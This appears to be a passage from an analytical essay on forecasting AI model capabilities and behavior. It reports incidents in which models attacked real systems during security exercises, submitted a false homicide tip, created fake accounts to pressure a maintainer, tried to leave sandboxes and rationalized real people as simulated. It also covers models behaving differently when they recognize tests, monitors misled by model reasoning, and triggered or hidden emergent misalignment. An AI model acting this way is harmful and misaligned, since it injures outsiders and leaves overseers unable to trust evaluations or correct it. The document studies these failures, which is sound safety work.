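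Capability scores are therefore only partly regular. They are fairly regular when the test, the training text and the post-training method all stay the same. Much of the apparent irregularity that remains comes from small tests, all-or-nothing marking or poorly tuned small models, and developers can reduce all three by spending more or measuring differently. Changing the post-training method disrupts regularity more seriously. In early 2024, developers could not have learned from any set of small runs without reinforcement learning how much it would add to a model with GPT-4o's loss.

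Capability results arrive quickly and in large numbers, but they fail the feedback condition because they are noisy, can have several causes, and concern tests that will soon be obsolete. A researcher who runs the same private test every week for a year, with thousands of questions and a stable setup, has reasonable conditions for learning to predict scores on that test. Kahneman and Klein call this kind of narrow expertise fractionated. It would give colleagues little reason to trust the researcher's intuition about a new test, and even less reason to trust it about whether a model will be useful in a job that no test resembles.

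## Behavior: rare events, changing contexts and missing feedback

A researcher who forecasts a benchmark score can run the benchmark and learn the answer the same day. Forecasts of how a model will behave after release are much harder to check. The behavior may be too rare to show up in a test of ordinary size, or it may depend on a situation that nobody thought to test. The model may also act differently because it recognizes the test. When something goes wrong in real use, the developer may not find out for months, and researchers may disagree about why it happened.

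### How much a clean test can rule out

Suppose that a developer gives a model 1,000 chances to do something harmful and it never does. If the true rate of the behavior is p, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − p)^1000

If a model behaves harmfully in about 0.3% of trials, the chance of seeing no harmful behavior in 1,000 independent trials is 5%. A developer who sees none can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%. After n clean trials, the limit is roughly 3/n. At a rate just under 0.3%, a model that handled a million conversations a day would behave harmfully in almost 3,000 of them.

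A behavior that occurs once in 100,000 conversations is much harder to find. A test of 100,000 conversations has a 63% chance of producing it at least once, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 300,000 conversations. Even then, the test will probably produce only a few cases, too few to estimate the rate well. To get a standard error of a tenth of the rate, a developer would need about 100 cases, which would take about 10 million conversations to collect.

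Long tasks make tests of this size impractical. In a set of security incidents Anthropic investigated in 2026, each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Running a ten-hour task 300,000 times would take 3 million hours of model time.

Tests that find no instances of a behavior also do little to correct a bad forecaster. Suppose one researcher thinks a behavior occurs once in 10,000 trials and another thinks it occurs once in a million. The first expects a 1,000-trial test to find nothing about 90% of the time, and the second about 99.9% of the time. Both will usually look right, although their estimates differ by a factor of 100.

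### Situations that tests leave out

These calculations assume that the test is a random sample of real use, which it rarely is. The rate of a behavior after release is a sum over all the contexts in which people use the model:

P(behavior) = Σ P(context) × P(behavior given context)

Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time in contexts that make up 0.1% of its use. The overall rate is 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000. A developer who tests on a random sample of real use needs about 30,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing the behavior. If the test set contains none of those contexts, the developer won't see it even after 10 million trials. A developer who knew which contexts to try would need only 29 trials for the same 95% chance.

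The overall rate can also change while the model stays the same. If those contexts grow from 0.1% of use to 2%, perhaps because customers start giving the model longer tasks, the behavior becomes 20 times as common.

Anthropic had a real case of this kind in 2026. Several of its Claude models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. In four incidents, involving seven runs in all, models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work and found no other case as severe.

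Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 70 million. Yet when Anthropic recreated the exercise as a simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. That figure is probably too high, because the automated system running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behavior. Still, the behavior seems to have been rare mainly because the situation was rare. Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal this behavior, and the company had never tested a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

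Anthropic also measured how often models tried to break out of their sandbox, the closed environment they run in, during programming tasks unrelated to security. The two tests ranked the models quite differently.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in programming tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
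| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The correlation between the columns is only about 0.2. A forecaster who knew that Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox would probably not have guessed that it would do something severely harmful in a third of the security exercises. Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact rates or the order of the models, because both depend on details of the automated system. This dependence makes the table weak evidence about any particular model, and it is also a reason to doubt that one test can substitute for another.

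### A false police tip

Feedback from real events avoids the problem of artificial tests, but it can arrive very late. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms or worked around restrictions on real websites. US federal, state and local government agencies ran some of the sites. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

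In one case, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18 the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted an invented tip, claiming it might have seen someone near the scene. Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. They called the delay "unacceptable" and found that their website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it.

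During a training run, a researcher sees a jump in the loss within seconds. The false tip was discovered only after ten weeks, and by then Anthropic had moved on to newer models such as Claude Fable 5.1. Feedback this slow may come too late for the next model as well as the one that misbehaved.

It is also unclear what to learn from the incident. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions, which prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out forms. The model may have a general tendency to invent facts when a task seems to call for them. Or it may have treated the form as a harmless exercise, because its job was to make up tasks and it failed to consider that someone might read the result. One event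 is not enough to tell which explanation is right, but the first predicts false statements in many other settings, while the second predicts trouble mainly when people send a model to live websites with vague instructions.

Anthropic describes most of the behaviors in its report as "persistence," in which Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. That description doesn't fit the false tip well, because nothing had blocked the model's task.

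Some incidents take even longer to discover. One of the four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't learn of it until August. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the relevant ones, which the company found while gathering records for METR.

### Answers that did not match conduct

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident in July 2026 during a security exercise that it ran 122 times with several models, deliberately leaving internet access on. UK AISI found that in 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept.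 *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21%. Even for a behavior this common, so few runs leave a wide margin of error, from about 11% to 35%.

During the exercise, Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas," as if they were part of a simulation. If it had made an honest mistake, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident with simulated tools, so nothing could reach the real internet. They edited the model's own summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection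 to the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

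Interviewing the model to predict its conduct would therefore have badly misled a researcher. The gap wasn't unique to Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the experiment frequently attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they answered that an attack would cause harm. The result depended partly on the question, since only three models showed a clear gap when the team simply asked whether the maintainer was real.

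Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning," in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, such as inferring that he was an AI agent because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant. Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than any other model they tested, including less capable ones, and every invalid argument they observed favored the view that the maintainer was simulated. Another possibility is that the model's safety training worked for direct questions but carried over poorly to long, difficult tasks. The two explanations could both be true, and UK AISI didn't have enough information about Mythos 5's training to test either properly. The replays also have the weakness that their maintainer really was simulated, so a model that concluded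 this was right, even if it reasoned badly.

Anthropic changed its view of its own four incidents as it studied them. On July 30, it described the three it then knew about as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. Six weeks later, it withdrew that reading and concluded from the same transcripts that the models' reasoning had been biased toward the answer that let them continue. The first reading suggests fixing the network connection, while the second suggests changing how Anthropic trains its models.

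Automated monitoring can make the same error. One of Anthropic's monitors checks transcripts after the event and flags reckless actions. When Anthropic tried it on Mythos 5's most serious incident, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed. A developer who relied on the first result would have become more confident that nothing was wrong. Such misleading feedback is typical of what Hogarth called a wicked environment.

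### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness creates a similar problem before release, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time when it takes a situation to be real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 90% of trials, the measured rate will be 0.5%. If it never suspects a test in real use, it will misbehave 5% of the time there, ten times the measured rate. Running more trials of the same kind would make the measurement more precise but would not correct this error.

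By October 2025, Anthropic had chosen not to publish the full results of one set of tests because Claude Haiku 4.5 so often wrote that it was probably being tested. The tests were three families of extreme scenarios that gave a model the chance to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes the company's explanation that it did not trust the scenarios to show what the model would do in real situations of that kind.

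A model may also suspect that it is being tested but not write this down. Researchers can look for such suspicions in the model's internal activity, though this is less direct than reading its words. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that researchers found signs of unstated suspicion in about 29% of the transcripts from behavioral tests of Claude Mythos Preview.

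UK AISI had this problem when it tested whether newer models were safer. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated security exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. The team could not tell how much of this decline came from better conduct and how much from models getting better at recognizing tests. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. The same doubt applies to Fable 5.2's low misalignment score.

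Evaluation awareness is also hard to measure. Mythos 5 raised the idea that it was in an alignment test unprompted in 2% of runs, but when the team asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it said an alignment test 45% of the time. The question may have prompted the suspicion, or the model may already have suspected a test without saying so.

Recognizing an artificial environment can also make a model behave worse, because it may conclude that nobody can get hurt. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but it stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. It might have been more careful on the real internet. Because a measured rate can be too high or too low, a developer can't simply add a safety margin to it.

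### Emergent misalignment

Even small changes in training can alter behavior in ways that are hard to foresee. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on a small, specialized set of examples. The set consisted of 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention or explain it. As expected, the model learned to write insecure code, and did so more than 80% of the time. But it also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a set of questions unrelated to programming, for example by giving dangerous advice or arguing that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did this on the same questions.

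The team called the effect emergent misalignment and surveyed other researchers about whether they would have predicted it. The effect was nearly absent in weaker models but rose to about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1. It disappeared when the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. Both versions of the training examples contained the same insecure code, so a forecaster who looked only at the code could not have told which model would become misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns something about the assistant's apparent intentions in the examples, although they consider the mechanism only partly understood.

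The measured rate also depended on how the team asked its questions. Some models seemed unaffected when they answered ordinary questions but gave misaligned answers when told to write them as Python code, a format closer to their training examples. In another experiment, a model gave misaligned answers only if the user's message contained a trigger, such as a specific word. A developer who didn't know the trigger could run a very large test and find no misaligned answers, as in the calculation about missing contexts.

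### Rates that depend on the measurement

Most studies of emergent misalignment use a second language model as a judge, which scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment. Researchers typically count answers that score below 30 as misaligned. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored the same set of answers with different judges and slightly different rules for scores exactly at the threshold. The share of answers counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

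They also fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on harmless but unusual material. After training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned, and after training on crude jokes and other toilet-themed text, 4.5% did. A 5% rate after harmful training may therefore be mostly an effect of unusual data. GPT-4o's 20% is well above this level, but the comparison is rough because the models and judges differ.

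In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a more controlled test with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and flattering agreement with the user. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a comparison model on the same prompts with good answers. These models showed almost no misalignment, so fine-tuning alone does not produce the effect. This fits with the results of Gupta and colleagues, whose harmless data was deliberately odd.

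Models with nearly the same overall rate of harmful behavior could still behave quite differently, since one might more often deceive people and another give dangerous advice. A researcher who correctly forecast the overall rate could still be wrong about which users would be harmed.

Incidental features of the data matter too. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 examples of safe advice seemed to correct the model's behavior, and it stayed well behaved through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team made the lengths similar, the rapid correction largely disappeared, and the second round of risky advice made the model behave badly again. The experiments used a single base model, so the role of length may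 differ in other models.

All of these studies reproduced some form of emergent misalignment, so the effect is real. But its size is uncertain, which makes it hard to learn from. Suppose a researcher predicts a rate of 4% and a study finds 12%. The researcher may have misunderstood how models generalize, or the study may have used a stricter judge, a different prompt format or answers of a different length.

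### Failures that developers never see

Developers learn about bad behavior mostly from their own tests and then train their models to pass those tests, so the feedback they get is selective, like the hiring manager's.

Suppose a model has 50 harmful tendencies and the developer's tests can detect 40 of them. The developer trains those 40 away, and the model now passes every test. The ten that the tests miss may all remain. Passing tests that the developer has trained against is therefore weaker evidence of good behavior than passing new ones. In practice, the training may also remove some of the ten, because good behavior can generalize, or it may only teach the model to behave well in situations that resemble the tests. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which attempts to remove emergent misalignment only hid it, so that models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a trigger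 appeared.

Anthropic's work on blackmail scenarios follows this pattern. The company reported substantial progress on the original versions, but that progress was little help in foreseeing the different failures described in its newer case studies, such as an agent that alters records or hides a change to a program. These case studies do not show that models became worse, because nobody had looked for these failures in the same way before.

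Selective feedback may also have affected the training of Mythos 5. Anthropic trained one version with a few exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible, and another without them. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was no larger than the company had seen between similar training runs. Employees found this version much easier to work with, and Anthropic released it. After the incidents, the company concluded that dropping the exercises had been a mistake.

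The people making that decision had clear, immediate feedback about usability but a weak, noisy signal about behavior. In a later experiment, Anthropic scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better. A version trained with a broader set of such exercises averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5. The company could have run this comparison before release, but it wasn't yet tracking biased reasoning closely.

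### Typical behavior and rare behavior

Most of what models do is easy to predict, even though so many failures can make them seem erratic. Someone who uses an assistant every day can usually tell that it will answer a cooking question politely, decline to help with a bombing and apologize when corrected. Post-trained models keep much the same character in many situations their training never covered. A researcher who reads hundreds of replies a week gets quick feedback on a fairly regular pattern, which is a good way to develop skilled intuition about ordinary behavior.

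Common behavior is also easy to measure. If a model flatters users in 20% of conversations, a random sample of 1,000 conversations estimates the rate with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, and developers can draw much larger samples from real use. Some trends also hold across models. The average score for biased reasoning was between about 4.5 and 5.9 for Anthropic's older models but below 2 for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, although the company had not been training against that problem specifically. Anthropic thinks the conduct in its security incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. On this view, only rare behavior is hard to predict, mainly because samples are too small.

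The evidence supports much of this, but typical behavior is regular only while training stays similar. Betley and colleagues raised the rate of misaligned answers to ordinary questions from zero to 20% by training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The trend can break even in normal development. Mythos Preview averaged about 2.4 for biased reasoning, and the later Mythos 5 averaged about 4. A forecaster who expected steady improvement would have been wrong about the model that later caused the most serious incidents.

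Rare behavior is also hard to detect because it can be concentrated in one setting, which a larger sample doesn't help with if it leaves that setting out. Mythos 5's attacks were rare across all of Anthropic's transcripts but very common in one kind of exercise, so more ordinary conversations would not have revealed them. For an organization that uses a model mainly for security testing, the rate in security testing is what matters. A researcher who has talked to a model every day for a year may be able to predict its reply to almost any everyday question, but has probably never watched it spend 20 hours on a task with no permitted solution.

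## How well researchers predict experimental results

Measuring researchers' intuition, as distinct from the accuracy of their formulas, requires asking them to predict results before they see them and then scoring the predictions. Few people have done this for AI research. The studies with human forecasters mostly concern benchmark scores, along with one surprising finding about behavior. The larger experiments have used AI models as the forecasters.

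### Choosing the better of two ideas

For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Five specialists in each of five topics read descriptions of two competing ideas and predicted which would do better on a set of benchmarks. They judged 45 pairs in all and spent about nine minutes on each prediction. The correct answers came from published papers.

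The majority of the five specialists was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%, no better than tossing a coin. With so few pairs, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.489 × 0.511 / 45) ≈ 0.146

so their true accuracy on such questions could be anywhere from about 34% to 64%. That rules out a high level of skill but not a modest one.

Wen and colleagues also picked out the most accurate specialist on each topic, and these five people were right 60.0% of the time. But they were chosen for their accuracy on the same 45 pairs, so luck inflates this figure. If five people guess at random on nine pairs, the highest scorer will get about 69% right on average. The specialists' answers were not fully independent, which would make that average somewhat lower, but 60% is still no evidence that any of them had skill.

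The specialists also didn't agree much with each other. Each sided with the majority 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if five people answered by tossing coins.

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs labeled with the winning idea, and gave it a tool for finding related papers. The system was right on 29 of the 45 pairs (64.4%), seven more than the experts. Wen and colleagues call this a large margin, but chance could explain it. If the system and the experts disagreed on 21 pairs, for example, and the system was right on 14 of those, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in five.

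The system's result on the full test set is much more certain. It was right on 77% of 1,585 pairs, with a margin of error of about 2 points. The outcomes therefore contained patterns that a forecaster could learn, even if the specialists had not learned them. The specialists often erred by choosing the more mathematical idea.

The extra training raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from about 52% to 77%. The 52% may understate its initial ability, because Wen and colleagues asked each question twice with the ideas in a different order and counted inconsistent answers as wrong, a rule they did not apply to the specialists. Still, the gain is large. The same training raised an older model, GPT-3.5, only from 45% to about 54%, so past outcomes seem to have been useful mainly to a model that already had enough knowledge to interpret them.

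The experiment doesn't show how well researchers judge their own projects. Someone who has worked on a problem for months knows the details of the setup and has seen pilot results, whereas the specialists had a summary and nine minutes.

### How researchers say they learn taste

AI researchers call the ability to pick promising ideas "research taste," and their accounts of how they acquire it resemble Kahneman and Klein's account of expert intuition. Wen and colleagues write that researchers develop this intuition through experience. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues in a 2025 series of essays that people quickly learn to write code and run small experiments because they soon see whether something worked. They learn to choose good problems much more slowly, since it may take months to find out whether a choice was right. A mentor can help by judging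 ideas the student has no time to test.

A researcher who finishes a project every four months will see only 30 outcomes in ten years, while Wen and colleagues' system learned from 6,000 comparisons. The 30 outcomes are also selective, like the hiring manager's, because the researcher never learns what the rejected projects would have produced.

These accounts are plausible, but they don't measure how accurately researchers predict results. A researcher who has become more confident over ten years may attribute that confidence to taste, but would need a record of written predictions to know whether their accuracy had also improved.

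### Knowing which results are predictable

A forecaster who is usually wrong can still be useful if they know when they are likely to be right. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Scientists answered about 20% of them correctly. This figure is not comparable with the 48.9% in Wen and colleagues' study, because many of the *SciPredict* questions asked for a number or a written answer, which a guess would rarely get right.

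The scientists also rated how feasible it was to predict each outcome without doing the experiment. They were right about 5% of the time on the questions they rated least predictable and about 80% of the time on those rated most predictable. Their overall accuracy was only 20%, so the second group can have included at most a quarter of the questions. But a laboratory that trusted only its scientists' predictions in that group could skip some experiments at little risk.

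AI models from late 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, were 14% to 26% accurate. Unlike the scientists, they were about equally accurate on the questions they rated predictable and the ones they rated unpredictable.

The scientists' ratings are compatible with Kahneman and Klein's warning that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because the scientists were rating the question. That is close to examining the environment, which Kahneman and Klein recommend. A chemist may know, for example, that one kind of reaction follows a simple rule and that another depends on impurities nobody measures. It is unknown whether AI researchers can sort their own questions by predictability this well. This matters most for behavior, where a confident wrong forecast could lead a company to release a model it should have held back.

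### Forecasts of benchmark scores

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, organized a contest in which experienced forecasters predicted the best scores on several benchmarks over the next four years. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best score at the time was about 7%. The forecasters expected it to reach about 13% by June 2022, but it reached 50%. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, they expected 57% and the best score was 67.5%. Samuel Bowman notes in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) that progress in one year had exceeded what the forecasters expected by 2024.

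They did, however, overestimate progress on a test of whether image classifiers can resist deliberately misleading pictures. The large error on MATH came from one model, Google's Minerva, which appeared right at the deadline, so the size of the error depended partly on Minerva's release date.

Later forecasts also underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and for "superforecasters," people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% probability on average, and the AI specialists 8.6%.

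The specialists did better, which suggests that knowing the field helped, but both groups thought the result very unlikely. The superforecasters had developed their skill on a different kind of question, and it seems to have transferred poorly. Their habit of assuming slow change may even have hurt them, since it is a sensible default in politics but not for benchmarks that go from almost nothing to saturation in two years.

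These contests covered the progress of the whole field, so they are weak evidence about whether a researcher could predict the score of a particular model with a known training recipe. The errors are also correlated. A forecaster who didn't foresee that models would learn to reason in steps would have guessed too low on every mathematics test, so several missed benchmarks may come from a single mistake.

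### The survey on emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence about predictions of behavior is a survey that Betley and colleagues ran before announcing that training on insecure code can make a model broadly misaligned. Mowshowitz's *On Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduces a post in which Owain Evans, a member of the team, described the survey when they released the paper. The team asked researchers to rate how surprising they would find each result on a long list of possible results, which mixed the real findings with other plausible experiments and outcomes. The researchers rated the real findings as highly surprising, especially the models' praise of Hitler and their hostility to humans.

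The respondents didn't know which results were real, so they could not adjust their answers to fit them. That makes the survey the best available reply to the many people who said after publication that the result was obvious. Referees also disagreed about how surprising it was. In the review file for *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, one calls the effect "very surprising." Another argues that it "isn't surprising," because earlier research had found that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses requests. Mowshowitz, replying to the same argument, says the earlier finding would not have led anyone to predict a model that praises Hitler. Neither referee's opinion counts as a forecast, because both had already seen the result.

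But the survey can support only a narrow conclusion. Evans called it "a little survey" in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Betley and colleagues left it out of the supplementary information published with the paper, so readers can't check its sample size or ratings there. They do write there that, to their knowledge, nobody had predicted this type of behavior.

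A larger sample would not have helped much, because a thousand respondents would still have been judging one discovery. The team also asked about that discovery because it seemed strange, which makes it a poor basis for estimating how often researchers are surprised. If researchers correctly predicted 90 results out of 100, and teams ran surveys only on the ten they found startling, every survey would show that researchers had failed. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up project, treats the responses as a sign of an "alarming gap" in understanding. There may well be such a gap, but its size can't be estimated from one surprising result.

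If the team had also run the other plausible experiments on the list, they would have known whether researchers rated the results that occurred as less surprising than those that didn't. A group could rate a real finding as very surprising and still be good forecasters, if most of the results they called surprising did not occur.

Some people had expected trouble in general terms. Colin Fraser, a commentator Mowshowitz quotes, had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways, but said he was still surprised. A prediction this broad is likely to come true, but a developer can't use it to decide which behaviors to test for. The survey's respondents had a harder task because the list contained specific results.

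A fairer test would also collect predictions for ordinary experiments. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) describes a small step in this direction. Three or four researchers, including the one running the experiment, predicted the results of each of six AI safety experiments. They did poorly, as did ten AI models. No one has published a large collection of advance predictions about AI behavior, so nobody can say how often experts get them right.

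### AI forecasters and changes in behavior

Studies with AI forecasters are much larger, because a model can answer thousands of questions cheaply. They can show whether a knowledgeable reader could predict behavior from the available information and what kind of help improves the predictions, but they don't measure human intuition.

For *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), Chen, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned 17 models on 32 sets of training examples and measured 16 kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and flattery. Forecasters predicted whether training a given model on a given set would clearly increase a given behavior. They were tested on five of the strongest models, with training sets that had not been used to develop the forecasting methods.

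They scored forecasters by how often a case where the behavior increased received a higher probability than a case where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Frontier models that only read the question and some of the examples scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models that forecast changes in their own behavior scored 0.45, slightly worse than guessing.

In the most successful method, which scored 0.80, one AI agent searched the training examples for signs of corruption, and another rated how strongly and broadly those examples pushed toward bad behavior. A simple equation, fitted to the outcomes of earlier experiments, then combined these ratings with how common the behavior usually was and how often the model already showed it.

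When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same four numbers and let it combine them by judgment, it ranked the cases almost as well as the equation, at 0.785. Its probabilities were less accurate, with an average squared error of 0.206, compared with 0.134 for the equation. The behavior increased in about 22% of cases, so answering "22%" every time would have been more accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol, with an error of 0.22 × 0.78, or about 0.17. Like Goldberg's clinicians, GPT-5.6 Sol combined useful signs less reliably than an equation.

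The outcomes in this study were answers to multiple-choice questions, so a good forecast may not carry over to open-ended conversation. When Chen and colleagues used their forecasts to remove harmful training examples, the models usually improved on the multiple-choice tests, but the benefit in longer conversations was unclear.

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) studied the side effects of training more broadly. They pushed three models toward each of 24 traits, from cooperation to spitefulness, and measured how every other trait changed. Some effects were the opposite of what one would expect in people. For instance, fine-tuning a model on examples of cooperative behavior made it more willing to comply with harmful requests.

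Claude Opus 5.5 predicted these side effects from a description of the experiment, and its forecasts had a rank correlation of at most about 0.35 with the results. (A rank correlation is 1 if the predicted order matches the real one and 0 if the orders are unrelated.) A forecast based on how similar traits occur together in human personality did about as well, at 0.32. Results from the same experiment on other models were the best predictor, at 0.71.

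Side effects are therefore quite regular, since models tend to share them, but a forecaster can't easily work out the pattern by reasoning about what the traits mean. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) similarly found that, even with generous help, models' predictions of their own behavior were less accurate than the average behavior of other models. A developer may therefore learn more from an inexpensive trial on a similar model than from an expert's opinion. The trial won't predict the result well when the new model differs in a way that matters, as GPT-4o differed from its weaker predecessors in emergent misalignment.

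### What past results add

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) measured AI models' intuition about a new problem before the models had seen any results on it. They had models propose changes to working solutions for eight small machine-learning tasks, such as predicting taxi fares and identifying dog breeds. Half the changes were meant to improve the solution and half to worsen it while still looking reasonable. Five frontier models then predicted the new score for each of 269 proposed changes.

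Claude Opus 5.5 was the best forecaster. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49, meaning they shared about half of their variation with the actual results, and it got the direction of the change right 82% of the time. It systematically underestimated the size of the changes. Its accuracy also varied widely by task, with an R² of 0.94 for recognizing toxic comments and 0.39 for dog breeds. In one dog-breed experiment, GPT-6 Astra proposed a setting that it predicted would make the classifier worse. Opus 5.5 predicted a large drop, but the score rose considerably.

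GPT-6 Astra's R² ranged even more widely, from 0.81 to 0.02. An average over all eight tasks would hide this fractionated expertise. Part of the remaining error may be noise, because Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once and some of the measured changes came from chance. They didn't test human forecasters, so it's unclear whether an experienced engineer would have done better.

Researchers may learn the wrong lesson from a bad result if the idea was good but implemented badly. To check for this, Bansal and colleagues had two models implement the same 66 ideas, and the results were nearly the same for 58 of them. On small, well-specified tasks, at least, the outcome mostly reflected the idea rather than the implementation. Open-ended ideas were the main exception, because the two models effectively ran different experiments.

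In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 real experiments and had Claude Opus 5 predict how much new changes would help, first without records of earlier experiments in the same setting and then with them. This is close to a direct test of the feedback condition, since the model and the questions stayed the same and only its access to those records changed.

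| What the experiments measured | Past results supplied | Rank correlation without them | Rank correlation with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss of a small standard model | 320 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Pretraining loss of a diffusion model, which fills in hidden words | 536 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Math score after learning from a stronger model's solutions | 180 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Programming score after reinforcement learning | 34 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
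| Speed of running a finished model | 457 | 0.54 | 0.88 |

The average rose from 0.51 to 0.77. In the first setting, Wang and colleagues found that raising the model's reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest improved its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while supplying the records at the lowest effort raised it to 0.89. They also tried 13 models as forecasters, and the weakest with records did better than the strongest without them.

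Seeing 244 results from four other pretraining setups, and none from the target setup, also helped, though less. It raised the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73. But past cases can mislead a forecaster who applies them mechanically. A simple method that looked for similar experiments predicted that a variant of Muon, a training algorithm, would lower the loss, because similar changes had helped in other setups. The new setup already used Muon, however, and the variant raised the loss. Opus 5 predicted the result almost exactly without seeing any past results.

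The experiment shows that the outcomes of past experiments contain information that general knowledge can't replace, but it doesn't show how much of that information a human researcher would absorb. The AI model reads hundreds of complete records at once, and someone else has already chosen and organized them. A person learns from such records over several years, and may forget the early cases or explain away their own failures.

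### Comparing loss, capabilities and behavior

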